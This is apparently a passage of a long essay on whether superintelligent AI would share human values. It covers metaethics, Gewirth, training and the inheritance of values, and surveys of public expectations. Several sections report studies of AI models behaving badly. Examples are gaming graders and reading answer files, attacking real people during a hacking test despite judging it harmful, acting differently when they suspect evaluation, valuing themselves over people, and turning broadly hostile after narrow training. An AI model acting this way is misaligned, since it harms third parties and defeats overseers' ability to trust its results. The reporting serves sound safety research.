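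Internalists can also say that an amoralist isn't making moral judgements. When he says that stealing is "wrong", he means only that other people call it wrong. Some add that the link between judgement and motive holds only for people who are psychologically normal, or who reason well about what to do. Even so, some cases are difficult for internalists. A woman who has helped the poor for twenty years might decide that she has done enough and lose all motivation to continue, while still sincerely believing that she ought to.

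Dung's best argument assumes that strong internalism is true. If so, an AI that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everybody into paperclips hasn't made a genuine moral judgement. This conclusion is about how to describe the AI and does nothing to prevent the killing, so it is, as Dung says, "not comforting."

His point shows that the word "recognise" is ambiguous. If recognising a moral truth means being able to state it, explain it and apply it to new cases, greater intelligence probably helps, but a fraudster can do all of that without caring. If it means grasping the truth in a way that motivates a person to act on it, then recognition motivates people by definition, but nobody has shown that intelligence brings that kind of grasp. The moral-discovery argument works only if both premises are true on the same meaning of the word. Some realists think such a meaning exists, because they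 believe a person who really understood cruelty couldn't be indifferent to it. This may be true of people, who know what pain feels like and began life with some sympathy.

### Gewirth's argument from action

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive duties from facts, starting with what anyone who acts already accepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains the argument clearly.

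1. Ana acts for a purpose, so she must think that growing vegetables is worthwhile, at least enough to pick up the spade. The purpose doesn't have to be a decent one, and a burglar thinks burglary worthwhile in the same sense.
2. Whatever her purposes are, she needs freedom, meaning control over what she does, and well-being, which includes life, health and food. She must therefore regard both as necessary goods.
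3. She must accept that she has to have freedom and well-being.
4. She must therefore hold that other people should not interfere with them, which amounts to claiming a right to them.
5. Her only ground for claiming this right is that she is an agent with purposes. Other people are agents too, so she must accept that they all have the same right.

Gewirth concluded that anyone who acts but denies other agents' rights contradicts himself. Under his supreme moral principle, agents must respect the freedom and well-being of the people their actions affect as well as their own. They must also help people who can't secure these for themselves, if they can do so without a comparable sacrifice. The argument has no premise about human nature, so it should apply to any AI that acts for purposes.

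Teaching notes from Pomona College illustrate an obvious objection to the last step. A man could claim rights because he is right-handed, and accept that he would have none if he were left-handed. Gewirth's defenders can answer that the earlier steps force him to claim rights simply because he is an agent, so he would have to claim them even if he were left-handed. This seems to be a good answer if the earlier steps work.

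The weakest step is the fourth, from "I must have this" to "other people should not take it". A chess player has to keep her king safe to win, but she doesn't have to believe that her opponent ought to leave it alone. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that one person's reasons are not in themselves reasons for anybody else. He added that if wanting something badly were enough to create a right, Ana would also have to claim a right to success in all her particular projects. She could also consistently think that interference is neither allowed nor forbidden, while hoping that nobody interferes.

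Gewirth explains in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* that Ana's claim is at first only prudential, meaning she makes it to serve her own purposes. It becomes moral when she extends it to others. But if her claim means only that she has reason to demand non-interference, extending it shows only that everybody has reason to demand the same. Ana can agree with that and still ignore their demands. If her claim instead means that other people have reason to comply, it doesn't follow from her own needs.

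In *Williams' False Dilemma*, Deryck Beyleveld replies that Williams has misread the argument, which rests on what agents must accept in order to understand themselves as agents, and not merely on what they want. Beyleveld says that two agents, Albert and Brenda, have the same reason to defend their freedom, which is that each is an agent. Albert can't think of himself as this particular agent without also thinking of himself as one agent among others. So he must accept that Brenda's will has authority over her life, just as his has over his own. This shows that Albert has no better claim than Brenda. It is less clear that he contradicts himself if he treats her claim as sound and still acts against it, much as a chess player may think an opponent's defence sensible and still try to break it.

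Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated a version of Gewirth's argument into formal logic and checked it with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step. The proof was valid only after they added premises that Gewirth left unstated. One of these is that if an agent must regard something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to come about. The "ought" in their logic applies to the outcome without specifying whose reason it is, so the premise turns Ana's need for freedom into an obligation that also constrains everyone else. Williams would reject this premise. The check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they didn't set out to defend Gewirth.

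Kornai and colleagues want to use Gewirth's principle to make AI safe. They expect trained-in values to fade as AI systems develop but rationality to grow, because more rational systems would outcompete the rest. They therefore think it would be safer to tie an AI's ethics to its logic. But competition rewards the kind of rationality that helps a system achieve its goals, and a hidden contradiction in its views about rights might not put it at a disadvantage. Kornai and colleagues also acknowledge that a system could prove the principle and still act against it because of its other drives. They call this "Hume's problem" and propose to test different designs in a closed environment where the AI can only prove theorems. If engineers have to design the system so that logic overrules its drives, then intelligence alone won't make it behave well.

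### Whether an AI is the right kind of agent

Philosophers developed these theories with humans in mind. The internalist claim that moral judgements motivate psychologically normal people doesn't cover an AI, which need not be psychologically normal. Gewirth's argument starts from agents who judge their purposes to be good. A chess program steers towards checkmate without judging anything to be good, and a more powerful system that has goals only in this sense could do great damage without ever making that judgement.

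An AI might also have no feelings. If it has never felt pain, it may know everything people say about pain and still not see what is bad about it. A realist can reply that the AI could take our word that pain is bad, or that any mind clever enough to threaten humanity would probably be conscious, though no one knows whether it would be.

Dung finds some evidence in AI training that skill and goals can vary separately. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers have chosen, and they can train a capable system to pursue more or less any reward. Systems that play video games, for example, sometimes become very skilled at scoring points by going round in circles forever. However, a system that collects a reward may not want it in any deeper sense. Dung leaves open whether a wide range of rewards could produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.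 Developers also train language models on human writing, which may give them human values.

The moral-discovery argument needs all its premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each one combine into a larger doubt about the conclusion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 65% chance that moral truths exist, an 80% chance that a superintelligence would find them if they do, and a 30% chance that they would then motivate it strongly enough to follow them. The argument's chance of success is then 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 16%. That would be a reason for some hope, and Häggström likewise concludes that this possibility lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

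### If the argument succeeded

An AI that followed the true morality might still not share human values, because people might not like what morality requires. According to hedonistic utilitarianism, what matters is total pleasure minus pain. Bostrom considered what would happen if this theory were true and a superintelligence acted on it. The AI would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Human brains don't produce pleasure very efficiently, so it would use us as raw material.

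Bostrom, quoted by Häggström, suggested a compromise in which the AI converts almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but leaves people the Milky Way. An AI that cared only about total pleasure would have no reason to accept this, since it could turn the Milky Way into hedonium too. The compromise makes sense only if people can decide what the AI values, and then the AI's goodness depends on them.

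An AI that followed a less exotic moral theory could also be unwelcome. If the true morality counts every child equally, the AI might take the money a mother would spend on her daughter's bicycle and buy medicine for a stranger's child. If the true morality gives heavy weight to animal suffering, the AI might close most farms. But an AI that obeyed Gewirth's principle would protect everyone's freedom and well-being, so it would be much easier to live with. How a perfectly moral AI would treat people depends on which moral theory is true, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

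Kornai and colleagues doubt that our moral values suit AI systems at all. Our rules against killing make sense for creatures who die once, but they may mean little among minds that can copy themselves and restart from a backup. Such minds might reach a morality that is right for them but gives little guidance on how to treat a creature with only one life.

Some realists accept all this. Dung says that if morality required human extinction, "we probably ought not to resist it". That position is consistent, but it offers little comfort to someone who hoped that a moral AI would keep her family alive. Bostrom also discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that designers instead aim for an AI that does what we would want if we were "more the people we wished we were", a phrase quoted in *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018). Such an AI might leave the mother free to prefer her own daughter, because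 she would probably still want to on reflection.

Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, think that ethically superhuman machines would mean a radical end to human exceptionalism, and advise people to be careful what they wish for. It would also be hard to tell whether a machine was ethically superhuman. If an AI announced that morality forbids something most people cherish, it might have discovered a moral truth, reasoned badly, or lied to get something it wants. If slaveholders had built a machine wiser than themselves, they would have faced the same question when it condemned slavery, and they would probably have switched it off.

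## The case that AI will learn its values from us

Many people who doubt that a machine could discover moral truths still expect AI to share human values because of how it is trained. Developers train today's AI on a vast amount of human writing and then on human judgements of its answers. A child picks up values from the people around her in a similar way, so perhaps an AI will too. This argument doesn't depend on moral truths existing, and it is compatible with the independence view because the good values would come from upbringing instead of intelligence.

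### What training passes on

A language model starts by learning to predict text. Developers give it part of a passage, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the numbers inside the model to make the real word slightly more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times. To continue "When he found out that she had spent his savings, he felt", the model needs to have learned not only grammar but also something about money, trust and anger. By the end of this stage, it has learned a lot about what people praise, forgive and condemn.

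A language model learns about bad conduct the same way it learns about good conduct, by predicting human writing. That writing includes ransom notes, racist pamphlets and swindlers' letters to widows, and training rewards a good guess at a swindler's next word as much as at a nurse's. The model can then write convincingly as either.

Later training favours some of these voices over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, credits this method with turning unruly models into polite chatbots that made fewer racist and misogynistic remarks. He adds that it can also make them too agreeable, because they learn to give whatever answer is most likely to get a thumbs up.

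Developers can also write down principles, such as honesty and care for the user, and reward answers that follow them. The result then depends less on the tastes of individual raters. But developers still have to choose the principles, and a person or another AI still has to judge whether an answer follows them.

Models also train on tasks that a program can mark automatically, such as maths puzzles and coding problems, where they are rewarded for success however they achieve it. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes one theory of why chatbots sometimes behave badly. On this theory, training on good and bad answers improves a model's values, training on automatically marked tasks makes them worse, and the model's character depends on how the two combine.

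None of this shows whether a well-behaved model cares about anyone. A model trained on ratings could learn to value avoiding cruelty for its own sake, or it could learn only which sentences raters like. Either way, it would give the same answers to the training questions, so the most informative tests use unfamiliar questions, long tasks, or situations where nobody seems to be checking.

### The comparison with children

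The economist Robin Hanson compares AIs to children in the title of his 2023 Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson's explanation of his reasoning to the AI researcher Katja Grace. Hanson argued that companies want AIs that customers like, and that the best way to get them is to make AIs act as though they had our values. Schools and families similarly press children to act as though they held adult values, and the children eventually come to hold them.

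Acting as if you have a feeling does sometimes produce it. A boy whose parents make him visit his grandfather every Sunday may come to love him. But the boy already felt pain, needed company and probably minded when other children cried, all without being taught. Upbringing shapes feelings like these, and nobody knows whether learning to predict text produces anything similar. Grace made a related objection, that humans are all the same kind of animal and so can differ only so much, whereas an AI could have any values. When Hanson said that people had made ChatGPT care about Star Trek versus Star Wars, she replied that it could briefly pretend to care.

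Hanson replied that human values have varied enormously, for example on family, work and religion. He also argued that people rarely know what they fundamentally want. A woman may not know whether she wants money to be liked or wants to be liked to make money, so she is badly placed to complain that an AI wants the right things for the wrong reasons. He is probably right that people understand their own motives poorly, but those motives still affect what they do. A man who befriends someone for her money will leave when it runs out, whether or not he knows why he liked her.

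Hanson's own theory gives a stronger reason for doubt. He thinks values change with circumstances. Foragers and farmers held different values, and people have partly returned to foragers' values as growing wealth has eased the pressures of farming. An AI that can copy itself and never goes hungry is in circumstances very unlike ours, so on this theory its values should drift away from ours.

Hanson accepts that. Hanania writes in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson expects AIs to have something in common with us for a while, but thinks the planet's eventual rulers are highly unlikely to resemble us much. Hanson doesn't see this as a special problem with AI, because our ancestors took the same risk when they had children. This is little comfort to someone who hopes AI will still care about people in a thousand years, even if she is willing to regard AIs as humanity's heirs.

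### A mother's care

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, doesn't expect AI to develop good values on its own. In August 2025, he said that technology companies should give their models "maternal instincts" (Fortune, 2025). He reasoned that a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Futurism, *Mommy Issues*). In a later talk in Toronto, he said that AIs need to care about us more than themselves, and that only such AIs would protect people from rogue ones (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). He called the proposal the best he could do so far.

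Hinton's proposal is about what an AI wants, which is the right target if the worry is that AI will understand people without caring about them. He also answers the fear that an AI would rewrite itself, saying that most AI mothers would keep their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want us to die. Dung's footballer keeps the goal of helping his team win for a similar reason.

Nobody knows how to give an AI a maternal instinct. Mothers love their babies because evolution prepared them to and because caring for a child day after day strengthens that love, not because they have read about motherhood. A language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about mothers and can describe their love well, and training on ratings would reward it for sounding like a mother. Mothers also decide when their children go to bed and what they eat. On one of his slides, Hinton hoped that AI would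 want humans to realise their "full but rather limited potential", but many adults would prefer to decide for themselves what to do with theirs.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motives can still be safe if it follows instructions in the situations that matter. Developers would then have a smaller task, because they would need the AI to behave reliably in dangerous situations but would not need to reproduce human love in it.

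### Larger models and human moral judgements

If AI inherits values from human writing, models that have learned more from that writing should make moral judgments closer to people's. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) tested this in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. They gave 52 models dilemmas similar to those in the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Among open-source models, the larger ones were closer to human choices. But newer versions of a model weren't consistently closer than older ones, and many models put too much weight on particular principles.

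Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 model configurations with between 270 million and a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He generated 10,000 dilemmas that varied nine factors, including the characters' age, social status and fitness, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were crossing the road legally. He measured how much each factor changed the chance that a model would spare someone. For example, if a model spared characters 60% of the time when they were young and 40% when they were elderly, its score for age would be 0.2.

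This gave every model nine scores, which Takemoto compared with the nine scores for human participants as a group. He measured each model's distance from human judgement by squaring the nine differences, adding them up and taking the square root. He found that this distance falls roughly in proportion to the model's size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human answers, and one a thousand times as large is about half as far away. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially among the smaller ones.

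This is good evidence that larger models know more about human moral judgement. Takemoto points out that the nine factors produce far too many combinations for a model to have memorised the answers. But the skilled fraudster could do well on such questions too, so the test measures moral competence and gives little evidence of moral motivation.

One objection is that safety training explains the result. Takemoto favoured models that had been trained further after learning from text, because models without that training often give unreliable replies. His data therefore can't separate what a model learned from text from what it learned from ratings. Larger models may also have had more careful safety training. Because training methods have improved over time, he tested whether a model's release date mattered, and found no significant difference once he allowed for size. This is only weak evidence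 against the objection, because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and a release date doesn't show how much effort a company put into safety.

A better test would compare models of many sizes before and after their later training. If safety training explained the result, the inheritance argument would still hold in a weaker form, because people also pass on their values through ratings. But it would no longer be reasonable to hope that models gain good values just by getting larger.

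### Preferences nobody chose

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues investigated whether models have coherent values or merely repeat opinions. They had models make many choices between possible outcomes, then checked whether the choices matched a single ranking. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has no such ranking. More capable models made more consistent choices.

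Evidence that AI models have consistent preferences partly supports the inheritance argument, because a mind can hardly share our values if its preferences change from one question to the next. But consistent preferences aren't necessarily good ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models valued themselves above certain people, even though developers had trained them to be harmless. They conclude that adjusting models' outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them as they become more independent. Their evidence comes from hypothetical choices, though, and models may not act on those preferences, just as people don't always act on what they say in questionnaires.

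### Narrow training with broad effects

Also in 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that a small amount of bad training could change a model's behaviour in general. They took GPT-4o, a safety-trained OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained no other bad behaviour. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Alexander mentions that the model encouraged a bored user to take expired medicines and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

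The result weakens a simple version of the inheritance argument, because the good conduct from safety training gave way so easily. The villainous character that emerged was also recognisably human, and the model presumably learned it from human writing. Consistent with this, when the user in the examples wanted the same kind of insecure code for a computer security class, the model didn't start behaving badly in general. It was as though the model were learning what sort of character it was from the reason for writing the code.

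Some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, nonetheless thought this was very good news. Developers can't teach a model every good act, but if a few bad examples can make it bad in general, a few good ones might make it good in general, because it has already learned from human writing which kinds of conduct go together. Alexander calls this a ray of hope, but he warns that such models would still change easily and a more capable AI might settle on principles we don't like.

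Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from narrow training was broad but varied from question to question. They could predict how badly a model would answer a question after the training from its internal activity on that question beforehand. This suggests that the training partly brings out tendencies the model already had.

Another experiment found that bad behaviour spread much less. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues, working for Anthropic, trained a version of its Claude model on the worst automatically marked tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated freely on tasks of that kind. Alexander reports that it was otherwise no worse than the ordinary model, and in ordinary conversation it refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers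 could get it to do such things by telling it that they would grade it and making the grader visible.

### What models say and what they do

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a more worrying gap. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network. The model went beyond the test and tried to deceive and attack real people who had nothing to do with it, though no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

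Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an honest mistake could explain what it did. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary. The researchers stopped a copy of the task just before the attack and added to the summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue, cut off from the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the test allowed it.

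With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But it attacked just as often, and even with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often did things that they had said, when asked, would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

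A high score on Takemoto's dilemmas would not have predicted this. The models had the knowledge, but it often had no effect on what they did. In the runs where a model attacked, it explicitly reasoned about harm to real people between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model.

But carelessness doesn't explain everything. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly bad argument in the models' answers about the target, and all of them supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. If the models had just been confused, some of their bad arguments should have supported the opposite conclusion.

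Mythos 5 seems to have behaved unusually badly. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the task from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, but says biased reasoning has become less common across its models and suggests that newer training is responsible. If so, developers have some control over the problem. But one of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it suspected that the researchers were testing its values. Mythos 5 failed to meet even Carlsmith's modest standard that an AI should follow instructions in the situations that matter.

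### High scores and real help

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks today's methods encourage the wrong motives. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the lectures he gave in Toronto that November. He argues that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

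For example, suppose that one model aims to help its users and another aims for high marks. As long as the marking is accurate, both write good code. Then a faulty test gives full marks to a program that doesn't work. The helpful model tries to fix the program, runs out of time and fails, while the other accepts the full marks. Training adjusts models towards whatever scored well, so every such fault favours aiming for marks over aiming to help. Punishing cheating works only when the marker detects it. Paul Christiano has warned that agents may respond to punishment by hiding their cheating better, according to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*.

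The comparison with children fits this argument too, because parents also make mistakes about when to reward a child. Owain Evans warns in his lecture slides that AI might learn to say nice things while hiding bad intentions, much as children learn to lie.

Recent tests show that the problem is common, but much worse in some companies' models than in others. For CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety gave models difficult tasks and left files containing the answers where they could find them. It did not explicitly tell the models to leave the files alone. OpenAI's Astra cheated least, in 48.2% of trials, and Grok 4.6 cheated most, in 81.5%. One of Anthropic's Opus models failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file of another agent's calculations. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, and opened the file a second later.

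A different test, by the security company Gray Swan, gave much lower figures for the best models. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* reports that, across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring system 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These large differences suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. They don't show whether the models with low figures are more honest or better at recognising a test.

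Developers are also trying to reward good methods, not only good results. Booth describes a technique from the startup Goodfire that uses signals from inside a model to detect when it is cheating. In early tests it sharply reduced cheating, but only in models about a three-hundredth of the size of the largest. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano said that better marking would help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

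Christiano told his Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, though he described any figure as a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over the same period at 15%, according to Gizmodo, as cited in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). There is strong evidence that training teaches models to cheat, but it is much less clear that cheating in tests would lead them to seek power. The results with Hacker Opus give some reason to doubt it, since its misconduct stayed mostly within graded tasks.

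### Whose values

Even if AI came to care about what people care about, people care about different things. Takemoto's human benchmark comes mostly from participants in Western countries, and he warns that the relationship with model size might look different if he compared models with particular cultures. For example, the original Moral Machine study found that people in a group of mostly Asian countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young over the old. A model that moved closer to the worldwide average could move away from what people in those countries think is right.

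Average human preferences also include prejudices. Participants in the Moral Machine tended to spare people of high social status over homeless people, so a model can improve its score by learning to do the same. Hinton hopes for an AI that cares about us, but one that faithfully learned these preferences would care about some people more than others.

Training text contains the values of many periods as well as many places. Some of Betley's collaborators trained a model to give birds their nineteenth-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. Alexander reports that it then behaved like someone from the nineteenth century in other ways too, asserting for instance that a woman's proper place is in the home, though the researchers had taught it nothing about women. The text it had originally learned from contained both modern and Victorian values, and training it on bird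 names changed which ones it expressed.

In practice, the people who train the model choose whose values it learns. They include the staff who write its principles, the workers who rate its answers and the executives who decide what will sell. Hanson expects customers to have a strong influence, because companies will build what people pay for, but customers' interests often conflict with other people's. A landlord might pay for an assistant that is good at finding reasons to keep a tenant's deposit, and that assistant would have learned its values from a human, but not from the tenant.

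## Why people expect an intelligent AI to be a good one

When people hear an AI described as more intelligent, they tend to expect it to be more moral too, even though few of them have read Kant on reason or know how a company trains a chatbot. Myers and Everett found this in nine experiments with about 3,900 British adults, the most direct evidence so far that the shared-values view comes naturally to people. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, although their supplementary notes are inconsistent about one of the nine.

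### Tom and OmegaAI

Most of the experiments concerned an imaginary AI called OmegaAI, and several also included an imaginary man called Tom. In one, 695 people each read a short description of either Tom or OmegaAI. Some read that experts had given the character a wide range of tests and found "extremely high" intelligence, while others read that the experts had found very low intelligence. Other groups read the same kind of report about morality. The researchers asked everyone to assume that the experts were right and to rate how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the character to be, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

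People who read about OmegaAI's intelligence were told nothing about its morals, but those who read that it was extremely intelligent rated its morality higher on average (3.49) than those who read that it was very unintelligent (2.55). For Tom, the averages were 4.85 when he was described as extremely intelligent and 4.25 when he was described as very unintelligent. People also inferred intelligence from morality, rating an immoral Tom as less intelligent (3.81) than a moral one (5.24).

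In a second design, participants rated the same character twice. They first read that Tom or OmegaAI had very low intelligence. Then they read that Tom had taken a new pill that made him intelligent "at a super-human level", or that a breakthrough in machine learning had done much the same for OmegaAI. Only the character's intelligence had changed, so anyone who raised the morality rating presumably thought the added intelligence made the character more moral. In the first experiment to compare the two characters in this way, OmegaAI's average morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54 and Tom's from 3.99 to 4.22.

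These results would be less surprising if participants took "intelligence" to include good sense or sympathy, as Rafizadeh does. In their later experiments, Myers and Everett therefore told participants to think only of the character's ability to achieve its goal, whatever that was. By this definition, a fraudster who always gets the money is highly intelligent. The independence view uses a similar definition.

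### Knowing more and caring more

In the later experiments, participants also rated moral competence and moral motivation separately, with three questions on each. The motivation questions covered avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The motivation ratings are more interesting because it is reasonable to expect a more capable mind to know more about morality.

In one of these experiments, 362 people rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after the sudden upgrade. Their average ratings, again from 1 to 7, were as follows.

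| Expected trait | OmegaAI before | OmegaAI after | Tom before | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 | 3.22 | 5.63 |
| Moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.78 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.48 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Danger | 4.68 | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.87 |

Ratings of moral motivation rose more for OmegaAI (d = 1.07) than for Tom (d = 0.56). Cohen's d measures the size of an effect, here as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much they varied from person to person. OmegaAI's rating rose by 1.75 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of people raised their rating of OmegaAI's motivation, and about 71% raised their rating of Tom's.

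In the last experiment, the researchers asked 365 people directly how the upgrade would affect each trait. Participants moved a slider between −50 (drastically reduced) and 50 (drastically increased), with 0 meaning no change. On average, they expected OmegaAI's moral competence to rise by 19 points (d = 1.25) and its moral motivation by 14 (d = 0.92). So most people say, when asked, that an AI that got better at reaching its goals would also care more about people. They aren't just letting an impression of cleverness colour their other ratings without noticing.

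Someone can expect an intelligent AI to be good and still agree that an evil genius is possible. Myers and Everett point out that their participants had probably never considered the independence view, which is a technical claim, and that they tested what people expect, not whether people reject that claim.

### How much the experiments show

The experiments don't consistently show that people link intelligence with goodness more strongly in machines than in humans, though the table might suggest it. A stronger link for machines would be odd, because people depend on one another and a clever man can see that cheating his neighbours will hurt him too. OmegaAI gained more than Tom only in the two experiments in which people rated the character before and after the upgrade. When separate groups read about high or low intelligence, the difference in expected motivation was much the same for both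 characters, and the slider experiment didn't find a reliable difference between them.

OmegaAI may have gained more than Tom in the upgrade story for two reasons. First, it started well below him, so it had more room to rise, and it still finished slightly behind him on motivation. Second, Tom's intelligence came from a pill. Myers and Everett cite earlier research in which people regarded humans with artificially enhanced minds as less moral, so the pill may have made Tom slightly suspect.

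Another problem is that OmegaAI starts out too stupid to follow a conversation, and such a machine can hardly want to help anybody. Its low initial rating for motivation may therefore mean that it has no motives rather than bad ones, and part of the rise may show only that it had become capable of caring. Even so, participants expected it to care about avoiding harm, when they could have expected a smarter machine to become more ruthless.

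In some of their pilot studies, Myers and Everett started with a more realistic AI. In one, 185 people rated an OmegaAI comparable to ChatGPT, then read that a breakthrough had made it "super intelligent". Its morality rating rose only from 3.22 to 3.46 (d = 0.22). In another, OmegaAI was an early autonomous agent no better than existing models, and the rating rose from 2.68 to 3.12 (d = 0.38). These modest effects are a better guide to what the public expects of the next few years than the large ones in the table.

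The pilot studies also came closest to measuring belief in shared values directly. In one, 331 people read either that experts expected AI to surpass the most intelligent humans or that experts thought it never would. They then rated how far AI in the near future would support the ethical values that humans agree are important. The first group averaged 3.20 and the second 2.57. Reading about a more powerful AI moved people towards the shared-values view, but even the first group's average was below the middle of the scale.

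All the participants were British and came from Prolific, the platform whose American users answered questions about AI noticeably differently from other survey panels. They judged characters from short stories and had nothing to lose by being wrong, so their answers may not show whether they would trust a clever AI with their savings. How much they knew about AI made little difference to their answers.

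### Trusting it more and fearing it more

In the slider experiment, people expected the upgrade to make OmegaAI more trustworthy, by 18 points out of 50, and also more dangerous, by 13. For Tom, both changes were about 4 points. These expectations are compatible, just as a family may trust a large, well-trained dog more than a badly trained puppy and still know that the large dog could do more damage.

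Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four of the nine experiments, less dangerous in two and neither in three. Myers and Everett suggest that two reactions compete. People see that a more capable AI could do more harm, but they also expect it to have kinder motives, which reassures them. If this is right, expecting goodness to come with intelligence makes people less afraid of powerful AI than they would otherwise be. The explanation fits the mixed results, though the researchers didn't test it directly.

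The slider answers also suggest that people understand the difference between knowing and caring. Those who expected a larger gain in motivation also expected a larger gain in trustworthiness. Among people who expected the same gain in motivation, those who expected more competence trusted the character slightly less. They may have been picturing someone like the skilled fraudster, who becomes more dangerous as he learns more about what his victims value. Still, most participants expected competence and motivation to rise together.

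### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation is the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities look better. For example, an interviewer may think a well-dressed applicant is more honest than a scruffy one. The effect can work even on people who reject the reasoning behind it. Myers and Everett mention an earlier study in which people judged wrongdoers to be less competent while saying that moral character should have no bearing on job performance.

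Myers and Everett argue that a halo effect can't be the whole explanation. It should improve impressions of every trait about equally, but participants expected intelligence to raise moral competence more than moral motivation. Learning that a character was more moral also raised its perceived intelligence more than learning that it was more intelligent raised its perceived morality. These are good reasons to reject an even halo effect, but an uneven one could still play a part. An impression of cleverness may spread further to qualities that resemble cleverness, and knowing moral norms resembles it more than kindness does. The rise in expected danger is harder to explain this way, because a halo effect should make a character look safer.

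A survey in Malaysia fits the idea of a partial halo. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people, nearly all students, to imagine asking a chatbot about personal dilemmas such as a conflict between religion and a relationship. Those who thought chatbots more intelligent or more likeable also thought them somewhat more moral. People who rated chatbots' intelligence one standard deviation higher tended to rate their morality only about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. A survey like this can't show which impression came first.

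Another explanation is anthropomorphism. People may have noticed that intelligence and decency go together in humans, and may assume the same of machines. Myers and Everett doubt that this explains everything, because it doesn't account for the differences between Tom and OmegaAI. But those differences appeared only in some experiments, so anthropomorphism remains a strong candidate. A better reason for doubt is that, in the Malaysian survey, students who rated chatbots as more intelligent didn't tend to see them as having more will of their own. They seem to have credited chatbots with morals without picturing a humanlike mind. Myers and Everett suggest asking about animals or imaginary aliens, which would show how far people apply the assumption to minds unlike ours.

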